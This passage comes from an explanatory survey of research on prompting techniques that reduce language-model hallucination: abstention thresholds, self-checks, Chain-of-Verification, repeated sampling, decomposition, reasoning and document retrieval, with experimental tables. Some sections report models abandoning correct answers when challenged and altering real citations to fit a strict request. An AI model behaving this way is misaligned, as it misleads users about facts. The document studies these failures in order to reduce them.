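Kalai and colleagues call a question with such a rule an open rubric. They propose it mainly for benchmarks, most of which reward guessing, and note that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Users can still state one, however. The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the use, because a made-up meaning for an abbreviation does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

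Rewarding abstention can produce the same threshold. If a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, the threshold is again 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because it is easier to understand, as the credit for abstaining equals the threshold. In a small comparison, wording the rule as a penalty seemed to work about as well.

### The SimpleQA experiment

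Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked each question without a scoring rule, then with rules that set confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

The researchers ran every version with and without their consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point. When the prompt didn't state this scoring rule, they applied it only in scoring.

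| Model | No rule, no check | Rule stated | Check only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models but left many errors in place. Without the rule, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong, for a score of 0.05. If it had withheld every wrong answer and kept every right one, it would have scored 0.49. Stating the rule raised its score to 0.18, about 30% of the way from 0.05 to 0.49, and the rule and check together raised it to 0.30, or 57% of the way.

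For Gemini and GPT-5, the check alone helped more than the rule alone. Adding the rule to the check gained only 0.02 to 0.05 points, depending on the model. But the check requires three responses per question, while the rule adds only one sentence.

When the penalty was zero, the rule was to always make a best guess. Claude Opus 4.5 had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Because abstaining has no benefit under this rule, the researchers replaced the consistency check with one that picked the better of two answers, which raised each model's accuracy by another one or two percentage points.

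Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the lower penalty and fewer than 90% at the higher one. In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not enough to avoid these negative scores.

Overconfidence could explain this even if the models followed the rule exactly. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, following a 75% threshold means answering, and it will lose points. Stating a threshold doesn't correct the model's overconfidence.

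### Penalties that barely change behaviour

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models hardly respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. They gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked the models to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses about 9 points per question on average.

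Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that favours any answer over none. They also trained a model on prompts that stated different penalties, so that it could learn to adapt to each one. The model became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models had to state their confidence as a number and decide whether to answer. They almost never abstained, and their stated confidence stayed about the same whatever the penalty. In another version, the researchers told the models to abstain if their stated confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

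The researchers then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models, but none reached zero. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides the points by one plus the penalty. Many wrong answers still cleared the threshold because the models' stated confidence was too inaccurate, with calibration errors of 47 to 85 percentage points.

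These results seem to conflict with the SimpleQA experiment, where a stated rule did make models abstain more. One difference is that Wang and colleagues never told the models the threshold. A model had to work out that a penalty of 10 points calls for 91% confidence, whereas the SimpleQA prompts gave the threshold directly, as the credit for abstaining. The questions also differed, in a way that may have affected abstention. A model can reason its way to some answer on a mathematics problem or pick an option on a multiple-choice test, but it may more easily recognize that it has never seen an obscure date. No one has compared the two wordings on the same questions, but adding a percentage takes only a few words, so it makes sense to include one.

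### Separating the answer from the decision

Models seem able to weigh gains against losses, but the six 2024 models tested in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) mostly failed to do so while also answering multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On difficult science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers kept the payoffs but replaced the question with a simple gamble among four options, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

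The researchers therefore split the task into three prompts. They first asked the model for an answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be right, and finally gave the payoffs and asked whether to answer or refuse. The table shows the average score per question across the six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which gives a threshold of 89%.

| Prompt | Medical exam (MedQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
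|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| All three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the payoffs helped a little, as did separating the steps within a single prompt for the science questions. Only the separate prompts made a large difference, but the average score with them was still about zero on MMLU and below zero on the other two sets, so a model that refused every question would have done as well or better.

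The separate prompts lowered scores when the penalty for errors was small. If a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a blind guess among four options had a positive expected score, so the models should have answered every question. They still refused some, and the average score on the science set, as a share of the maximum, fell from 0.35 without stated payoffs to 0.30 with three prompts. A user who wants ideas or a first guess is better off without such instructions.

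A user can copy the useful part of this method without stating any payoffs. After the model answers, the user can send a follow-up message asking for the probability that the answer is right, then decide whether to rely on it. Wang and colleagues likewise applied the threshold themselves instead of leaving the decision to the model. This approach works only as well as the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which varies widely between models and subjects.

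### Combining payoffs, confidence and principles

I-CALM, the main prompt that Zong and colleagues tested, combines three kinds of instruction. The first sets payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which imply a confidence threshold for answering of (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1), or 70%. The second requires the model to give a confidence score between 0 and 1. The third lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

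Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a simpler method. For this method, they asked for answers with confidence scores, without announcing payoffs or principles, and kept just enough of the most confident answers to match I-CALM's coverage. The table shows the results on PopQA.

| Model | Coverage of both methods | Error rate, I-CALM | Error rate, confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
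| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The simpler cut-off did better for GPT-5 mini. I-CALM did clearly better only for Llama, the weakest of the three models, and the difference for Gemini was small enough to be due to chance. Simply telling Gemini it could say "I don't know" gave 70.4% coverage and a 32.5% error rate, almost the same as I-CALM.

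Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative with the same coverage. Their measure adds the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it kept, then subtracts one. Abstaining at random scores zero, and withholding all the wrong answers and none of the right ones scores one. The score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama.

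Each part of the prompt did affect GPT-5 mini's behaviour, as the researchers found by removing one at a time.

| Version of I-CALM | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Abstention quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence score | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Surprisingly, the model answered more questions when the prompt asked for a confidence score. Without that request, it abstained on three quarters of the questions and withheld many answers that would have been right. Asking for a score seems to stop the model from treating any doubt as a reason to abstain. GPT-5 mini answered a similarly small share of questions when the prompt simply permitted it to abstain, so adding a request for a confidence score may be an easy way to get more answers from a model that abstains too much.

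I-CALM looks worse when judged by the payoffs in its own prompt. A model that never answered would earn 0.4 points per question. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34, because only 64.5% of its answers were right, and at least 70% must be right for answering to earn as much as abstaining. Gemini and Llama also earned less than 0.4 with I-CALM. With plain permission to abstain, GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.45 under the same payoffs.

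With GPT-5 mini, I-CALM gave about 36 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions, while plain permission to abstain gave 23 right and 6 wrong. I-CALM's additional answers were right only about half the time, so it is the better prompt only for users who will check each answer.

### Payoffs work as a nudge

Zong and colleagues tried four rewards for abstaining, keeping the rest of I-CALM the same. If GPT-5 mini had used the payoffs to calculate a threshold, it should have answered fewer questions as the reward rose.

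| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 37.9% |

Coverage stayed between 56% and 61% and was highest at the highest threshold. At an implied threshold of 90%, almost four in ten answers were wrong. Rewarding abstention made the model more cautious, but the size of the reward hardly mattered within this range.

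Tests with more extreme payoffs confirm that the model wasn't calculating. Without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left coverage at 69%. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 points to 40, the share of errors that the model withheld rose from 48% to 78%. But with 40 points for "I don't know" and only 1 for a right answer, the model should always have abstained, and it still gave 68% of the right answers it had.

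A user who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should therefore not expect 90% of the answers to be right. The number can make the model more cautious, but the user can only find out how reliable its answers are by testing it with that instruction on questions with known answers.

Payoffs also can't make up for missing knowledge. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered every question on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and got 87.3% wrong. With I-CALM it answered 73.6% of the questions, and 87.1% of those answers were still wrong. With permission to say "I don't know", it answered 16%, and 82% of those answers were wrong.

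The same model abstained far more often when Kalai and colleagues asked it the original SimpleQA questions. It gave no answer to 63% of them, without any instruction about abstaining. Zong and colleagues had set its reasoning effort to the minimum and required every response to begin with "Answer:", and either choice may have discouraged it from abstaining. The reasoning setting and the required format can apparently matter as much as an instruction about uncertainty.

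### "Be accurate" and other general principles

Many people add a line such as "be accurate" or "don't make things up" to their prompts. In the closest test of such a line, Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini each of I-CALM's five principles one at a time, alongside the payoffs and the confidence score. The table's coverage figures for single principles are inferred from the published scores. The last column includes the best guesses that the model gave after abstaining.

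| Principles in the prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error rate including best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| Tell the truth | 59% | 37.9% | 56.2% |
| Treat topics with respect and humility | 59% | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| Make no assumptions without evidence | 56% | 36.5% | 61.4% |
| All five | 56% | 35.5% | 55.0% |

Telling the model to be truthful reduced errors among its answers by about four percentage points, but only because it answered fewer questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about seven fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones. When its best guesses are included, it was wrong slightly more often than without any such instruction.

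The wording of the principle seems to matter little. A request for respect and humility, which doesn't mention truth, had the same effect as telling the model not to lie. Asking for evidence gave slightly better results among the answers but made the best guesses worse. Each of these instructions may simply signal that the user wants caution.

An accuracy instruction probably does even less in a prompt that gives the model no way to abstain. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 still got Greenland's national animal wrong when asked to be meticulously accurate. The instruction "If you aren't sure, say so" at least tells the model what to do when it can't be accurate.

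### Expert roles

Guides to prompting also often recommend giving the model a role, such as "You are an experienced historian". The evidence that this makes factual answers more accurate is poor. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, including experts and personal relationships, on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a role did not improve performance, and the effect of any one role was largely random.

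More recent tests found that expert roles can reduce accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 roles on six models, including small open ones such as Mistral 7B. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a minimal description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematics expert.

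Hu, Rostami and Thomason suggest that giving a model a role makes it focus on following instructions and recall facts less well. This would explain why longer role descriptions did more damage, but their experiments did not test it directly. The effect also depended on the model. Two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved at reasoning, coding and science tasks with almost any role, whether or not it matched the subject. The improvement seems to have come more from the extra text than from the expertise it described.

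None of these tests measured whether an expert role makes a model less willing to abstain. It might, since people expect an expert to have an answer. A role can also make an error harder to notice by giving it a professional tone. Anthropic's sample prompt addresses Claude as an adviser on mergers and acquisitions, but it also explicitly allows Claude to say that the report lacks the necessary information.

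Roles are more useful for style and format. Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that roles improved scores for writing and for extracting information from text. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that roles added expert depth but made responses less clear. Roles worked best for requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where the quality of a response depends partly on how it explains risks.

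## Trials of self-checking, repeated answers and step-by-step questions

A user can also ask a model to check its answer, to answer again in a new conversation, or to reason in steps. These techniques add no outside information, so they can help only when the model has the right fact, or some sign of doubt, that its first answer didn't use.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

The simplest check is a follow-up message such as "Are you sure?" or "Review your answer and correct any mistakes." In early tests, this often made answers worse.

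Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticize the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, so asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

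Earlier studies had reported gains from having models revise their answers, but they stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when revisions were stopped this way, but fell slightly, to 75.1%, when they were not.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative result and reports that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. But Huang and colleagues had tried that combination on GPT-4 Turbo, and told the model that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Accuracy on the maths problems still fell, from 91.5% to 88.0%, but the difference is only seven answers out of 200, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

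A check improves accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this comparison to models that interpret images. A net gain is harder to achieve as models improve, because there are more right answers to break. For example, a check might fix 30% of wrong answers and break 5% of right ones. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, the check fixes 15 answers and breaks two or three. If the model gets 90 right, the check fixes three and breaks four or five.

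In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested newer models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. After each answer, they sent one of two challenges, neither containing new information.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
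| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answers after that question but abandoned 93 right ones when flatly contradicted. A user could not have predicted from the models' initial accuracy which one would abandon right answers, or after which wording.

The newest models may be steadier, since the newer ones that Queen and Zou tested for *The shelf life of LLM findings* seldom backed down from correct answers. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models challenged with plausible arguments for wrong answers changed their answers more readily on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics.

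A safer way to use the question is to ask for only a yes or no and keep the original answer. A "no" is a signal to check the answer elsewhere, and the model cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Chain-of-Verification

A model that reviews its own answer has that answer in front of it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a check that hides it. A user can follow the same steps in a chatbot:

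1. Ask the question and save the answer as a draft.
2. Ask for a list of questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. Put those questions to the model in a new conversation, without the draft.
4. Give the model the draft and the new answers, and ask it to correct or remove anything that conflicts.

In one example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. Separate questions about their birthplaces produced "Chicago" and "Boston", and the revised list left both out.

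The third step matters because the model is more likely to repeat a false statement in the check if that statement is in the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured this by asking Llama 65B for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace, and for short biographies.

| Version | List entries that were right | Biography facts that were right | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
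| Check written with the draft in view | 29% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| All questions in one separate prompt | 36% | – | – |
| Each question in its own prompt | 32% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Own prompts, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | – | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison. Giving each question its own prompt made little further difference on lists, so one new conversation for all the questions is probably enough. The explicit comparison helped the biographies most, cutting wrong facts from roughly seven per biography to between three and four, while right facts fell only from about nine to just under nine. On lists, the best version removed about three quarters of the wrong entries but also about a third of the right ones.

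The method works when a model knows more than its draft shows. Only about 17% of the entries in Llama's drafts were right, but Llama answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The questions should be open, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", because a model tends to answer yes to a yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", whether or not that is correct. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final entries were right with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

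Llama 65B is an old model without instruction tuning, so these gains may not carry over to current chatbots. Later work applies the same idea differently. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), for example, trains models to verify their own answers and reports a better balance between hallucination and coverage than earlier methods.

The method also can't correct a fact the model has learned wrongly. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for someone will put it in the draft and repeat it in the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

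### Asking again in fresh conversations

Another technique is to ask the same question in two or more new conversations, with any memory feature turned off, and trust the answer only if it stays the same. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two guesses rarely match.

Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 people's birthdays. It knows 500 of the dates and always gives them correctly. For the other 500, it picks one of 365 dates at random each time. Asking each question once gives about 500 wrong answers. If the user asks each question twice and keeps only the answers that match, all 500 known dates remain, along with only one or two guesses.

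But if the model has a fixed wrong date for a person, perhaps because it confuses them with someone else, it will repeat that date in every conversation.

| Unknown birthdays with a fixed wrong date | Answers kept after asking twice | Wrong answers among them | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 501 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 of 500 | 601 | 101 | 17% |
| All 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

In the last row, asking twice doesn't help, and neither would asking ten times. Matching answers also mean less when there are few possible answers, because two random guesses at a yes/no question agree half the time.

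Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, work out how repetition helps on tasks where the prompt contains everything the model needs. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *N* attempts are wrong is

(1 − p)^N

One task was to find the sixth word of "She wore a bright red striped shirt to the party." Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered correctly 46% of the time. At that rate, ten attempts would all be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. But the user wouldn't know which attempts were right, and an answer picked at random would still have only a 46% chance of being correct.

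Rautenberg and Schippkus therefore add a judge, a second model call that accepts or rejects each answer. Their experiments simulated a judge that was wrong a quarter of the time. By their formula, about 28% of the answers it accepted in this task would be wrong. If an answer also had to win a majority of 17 further votes, that share would fall to about 0.5%. But the simulated judge made its mistakes at random, so correct votes could outnumber them. A real model might accept the same wrong answer every time.

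Rautenberg and Schippkus explicitly assume that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for attempts in fresh conversations, because each is a new random draw from the same probabilities. But independent draws can still give the same wrong answer. If a model gives one particular wrong date 99% of the time, ten independent attempts will all produce that date about 90% of the time. If *p* is zero, the formula gives 1 for any number of attempts.

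Asking the same question repeatedly works well for calculations. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve each maths problem several times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 76.7% with one attempt to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticized one another also used nine responses but reached only 83.0%, so the benefit came from the vote, not the criticism.

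When a model gives the same answer to a factual question most of the time, that is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, had GPT-5.1 answer each question seven times and withheld its answer unless the same one appeared at least four times. On MuSiQue, this caught only 5% of the wrong answers.

Requiring six or seven matching answers out of seven worked much better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this stricter rule caught 68% of the errors on average across three question sets, and about two thirds of the answers it withheld were wrong. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, so a user should expect somewhat weaker performance, but even one differing answer is still a stronger reason to doubt an answer than majority agreement is to trust it.

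### Breaking a question into parts

Repeated answers can agree because the model makes the same mistake each time. Decomposed prompting makes the model work out the answer in a different way. The user first asks the whole question, then opens a new conversation and asks for each fact separately, using each answer in the next question. For example, to find out which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, a user could ask which countries were the founding members, then what their capitals are, and then which capital is farthest north.

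Madhwal and colleagues tested breaking questions into parts on nine models, using 1,433 questions that require several facts. Smaller models became much more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 72% on one set when it received the parts together in one prompt. GPT-5.1 improved by only three points on that set, and its accuracy on MuSiQue fell by eight points when it answered each part in isolation. Chain-of-Verification also relies on asking about facts separately, so it may help stronger models less too.

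Disagreement between the direct and broken-down answers is still a good reason to distrust the direct one, but switching to the other doesn't improve accuracy. When GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed, both were wrong 67% of the time, the direct answer was right 18% of the time, and the broken-down answer was right 15% of the time.

One question was about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. Answering directly, GPT-5.1 gave 159 square kilometres. Working step by step, it named Lahore and gave 1,772. The reference answer was 310. If the model had contained the correct area, both methods should have produced it. It seems to have guessed differently each time, and neither method could supply the missing number.

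On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct answers were right 54% of the time. Keeping only those that matched the answer reached by breaking the question into steps would leave about 45 right and 20 wrong per 100 questions, and withhold the other 35. The error rate among the answers kept would fall from 46% to about 30%. In most of the remaining errors, both methods gave the same wrong answer, which this comparison can't detect.

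The researchers also checked every breakdown by hand, an advantage that a user lacks. A bad breakdown could cause a disagreement even if the direct answer is right. But models can often write a usable breakdown. Madhwal and colleagues inspected 120 written by Qwen2.5 72B and found that 103 were valid.

### Reasoning step by step

Asking a model to "think step by step", or switching on a chatbot's reasoning mode, clearly helps with problems that have steps, such as arithmetic or counting the letters in a word. If a step goes wrong, the model may correct it. Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' mathematical reasoning and found that the models often corrected them (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, 2025).

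Reasoning helps even with simple facts, though it is less obvious why. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one.

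Some of the gain doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still 26.2%. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. Related facts also helped. When the researchers took the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off, the model did better than with meaningless text of similar length.

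Reasoning helps mostly with facts the model has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't stored.

A model's reasoning can also build on false statements. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in Gemini's reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts where every stated fact was correct, and in 26.4% of those where at least one was false. On a second question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty explains part of the difference, but a difference remained between attempts at the same question. A user who can see the reasoning can therefore check a fact or two in it, and finding a false one is a reason to trust the answer less.

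Reasoning can even replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found such cases in Qwen3 models answering trivia questions. The paper suggests that longer reasoning about an uncertain fact adds no evidence and can lead a model to confuse similar names or build on unsupported associations.

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, found a related problem with strict requests. The prompt asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. This was hard to satisfy because much of the best-known work in computer science appeared at conferences. The table shows what the models returned. The first column covers entries with none of Niimi's three kinds of error, though some have minor mistakes.

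| Model | Real journal article | Real work, but not a journal article | Real work with altered details | Nonexistent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12% | 75% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 65% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 21% | 66% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 49% | 26% | 13% | 12% |

With reasoning, the models followed the instruction more often but also altered more real works to fit it. In one case, a model cited a NeurIPS conference paper as an IEEE journal article and invented a volume and page numbers. Such an error is harder to notice than an invented paper, because anyone who searches for the title will find a real paper.

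Niimi concludes that reasoning reduces honest violations of the instruction but increases distortions. The table also supports a more favourable reading, because with reasoning, a smaller share of the entries presented as journal articles were distorted or nonexistent. The share fell from about half to about a quarter for GPT-5.2, and from 38% to 34% for Gemini. A user who needs journal articles would get more real ones with reasoning, but would also have more false entries to identify.

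The prompt demanded ten entries with every field filled in and allowed no explanation, so a model that could correctly cite only six suitable articles couldn't return a shorter list or explain the gap without breaking the instructions. Niimi recommends letting models give an incomplete answer. A user could write "List up to ten articles, and fewer if you don't know of ten", although Niimi didn't test wording like this.

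### What each technique costs and catches

The table counts messages beyond the original question.

| Technique | Extra messages | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 1 | Those the model doubts when asked | Confident errors |
| Chain-of-Verification | 3, with all questions in one new conversation | Slips in a long answer about facts the model knows | Facts the model learned wrongly |
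| Fresh conversations | 1 per repeat | Guesses that vary | Errors that repeat |
| Breaking into parts | 1 per part | Gaps that the two routes fill differently | The same wrong answer by both routes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | None, but a longer response | Slips in calculation and failures of recall | Missing facts |

The number of messages only roughly indicates how many tokens a method uses, because messages differ in length. Madhwal and colleagues counted the tokens in their tests, including instructions and worked examples. Asking "Are you sure?" used 1.3 times as many tokens as the direct question alone. Breaking the question into parts used nearly six times as many, and generating seven answers and comparing them used 6.5 times as many.

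Asking a model "Are you sure?" takes less computation than comparing its answers from two routes, and sometimes works better. On a question set called CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer by both routes, so the comparison missed many errors. It scored 53, against 66 for a yes/no "Are you sure?", on a scale up to 100 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were justified. Counting warnings from either check raised the score to 75. On MuSiQue, where the two routes disagreed more often, the comparison scored 66 and "Are you sure?" only 38.

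## Trials of supplying documents, quotations and web search

A document can give a model a fact it never learned, which self-checks and repeated questions can't do. If the prompt includes a page that states someone's birthday, the model only has to find the date and repeat it instead of recalling it. The minimum error rates for unseen birthdays then don't apply.

A model can still give a wrong answer when it works from a supplied document. The document may be wrong or out of date, in which case a faithful answer will be wrong too. It may not contain the answer, or the file may never have reached the model. The model may also choose the wrong passage or misstate the right one, as in the invented summary in which TechCorp beat expectations.

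### When the documents lack the answer

Many company chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether these systems give wrong answers because the documents are poor or because the model reads them poorly. They call the documents sufficient if someone could use them to give a plausible answer to the question.

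Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The question asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "404" error for missing web pages its name. A text saying that the room was at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient. A text that only explains what a 404 error is and lists its usual causes is on the right subject but insufficient. Under this definition, a sufficient text can contain a wrong answer. The CERN story may be one, since Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the early web there, has called it a myth.

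Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the documents for each question were sufficient to answer it. Its judgments matched human judgments on 93% of 115 test cases. They then tested several models on three question sets. Documents helped the models answer more questions correctly, but also made them abstain less.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
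| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Fewer abstentions are welcome when the documents contain the answer, but the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the documents lacked it. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, one of Google's open models, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient documents may also have been harder, which could explain part of that rise. Gemini's figures probably exaggerate the effect too. Gemini declined every question when it had no documents, although it must have been able to answer some of them, which suggests that the prompt discouraged it from answering.

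Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. A relevant page might weaken the model's tendency to decline, as the name Andrej Karpathy did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is a guess, because Joren and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal workings.

Better documents wouldn't remove all the errors. Even when the documents were sufficient to answer the question, most models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Some of these errors came on questions that required combining several facts or doing arithmetic. In other cases the model may have read the document correctly and been marked wrong because the document contradicted the test's answer.

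Withholding every answer that the documents don't support also discards correct answers. The leading models were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient documents, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. Sometimes the documents supplied one missing piece of information, or a yes/no guess happened to be right. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgment of whether the documents were sufficient with the model's confidence. With this method, 2–10% more of the answers given were correct.

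A user can add a similar check by first asking "Does this document contain enough information to answer my question?" and requesting the answer only if the reply is yes. The 93% agreement suggests that models can make this judgment fairly well, though Gemini's prompt included a worked example, and agreement was 87% without one. Google has since built the check into a product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that breaks a question into parts and keeps searching until its documents contain enough information to answer.

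### Restricting the answer to the document

Anthropic advises users to tell Claude to rely only on the supplied documents and not on its general knowledge. This restriction works best if the model is also told what to write when the documents don't contain the answer.

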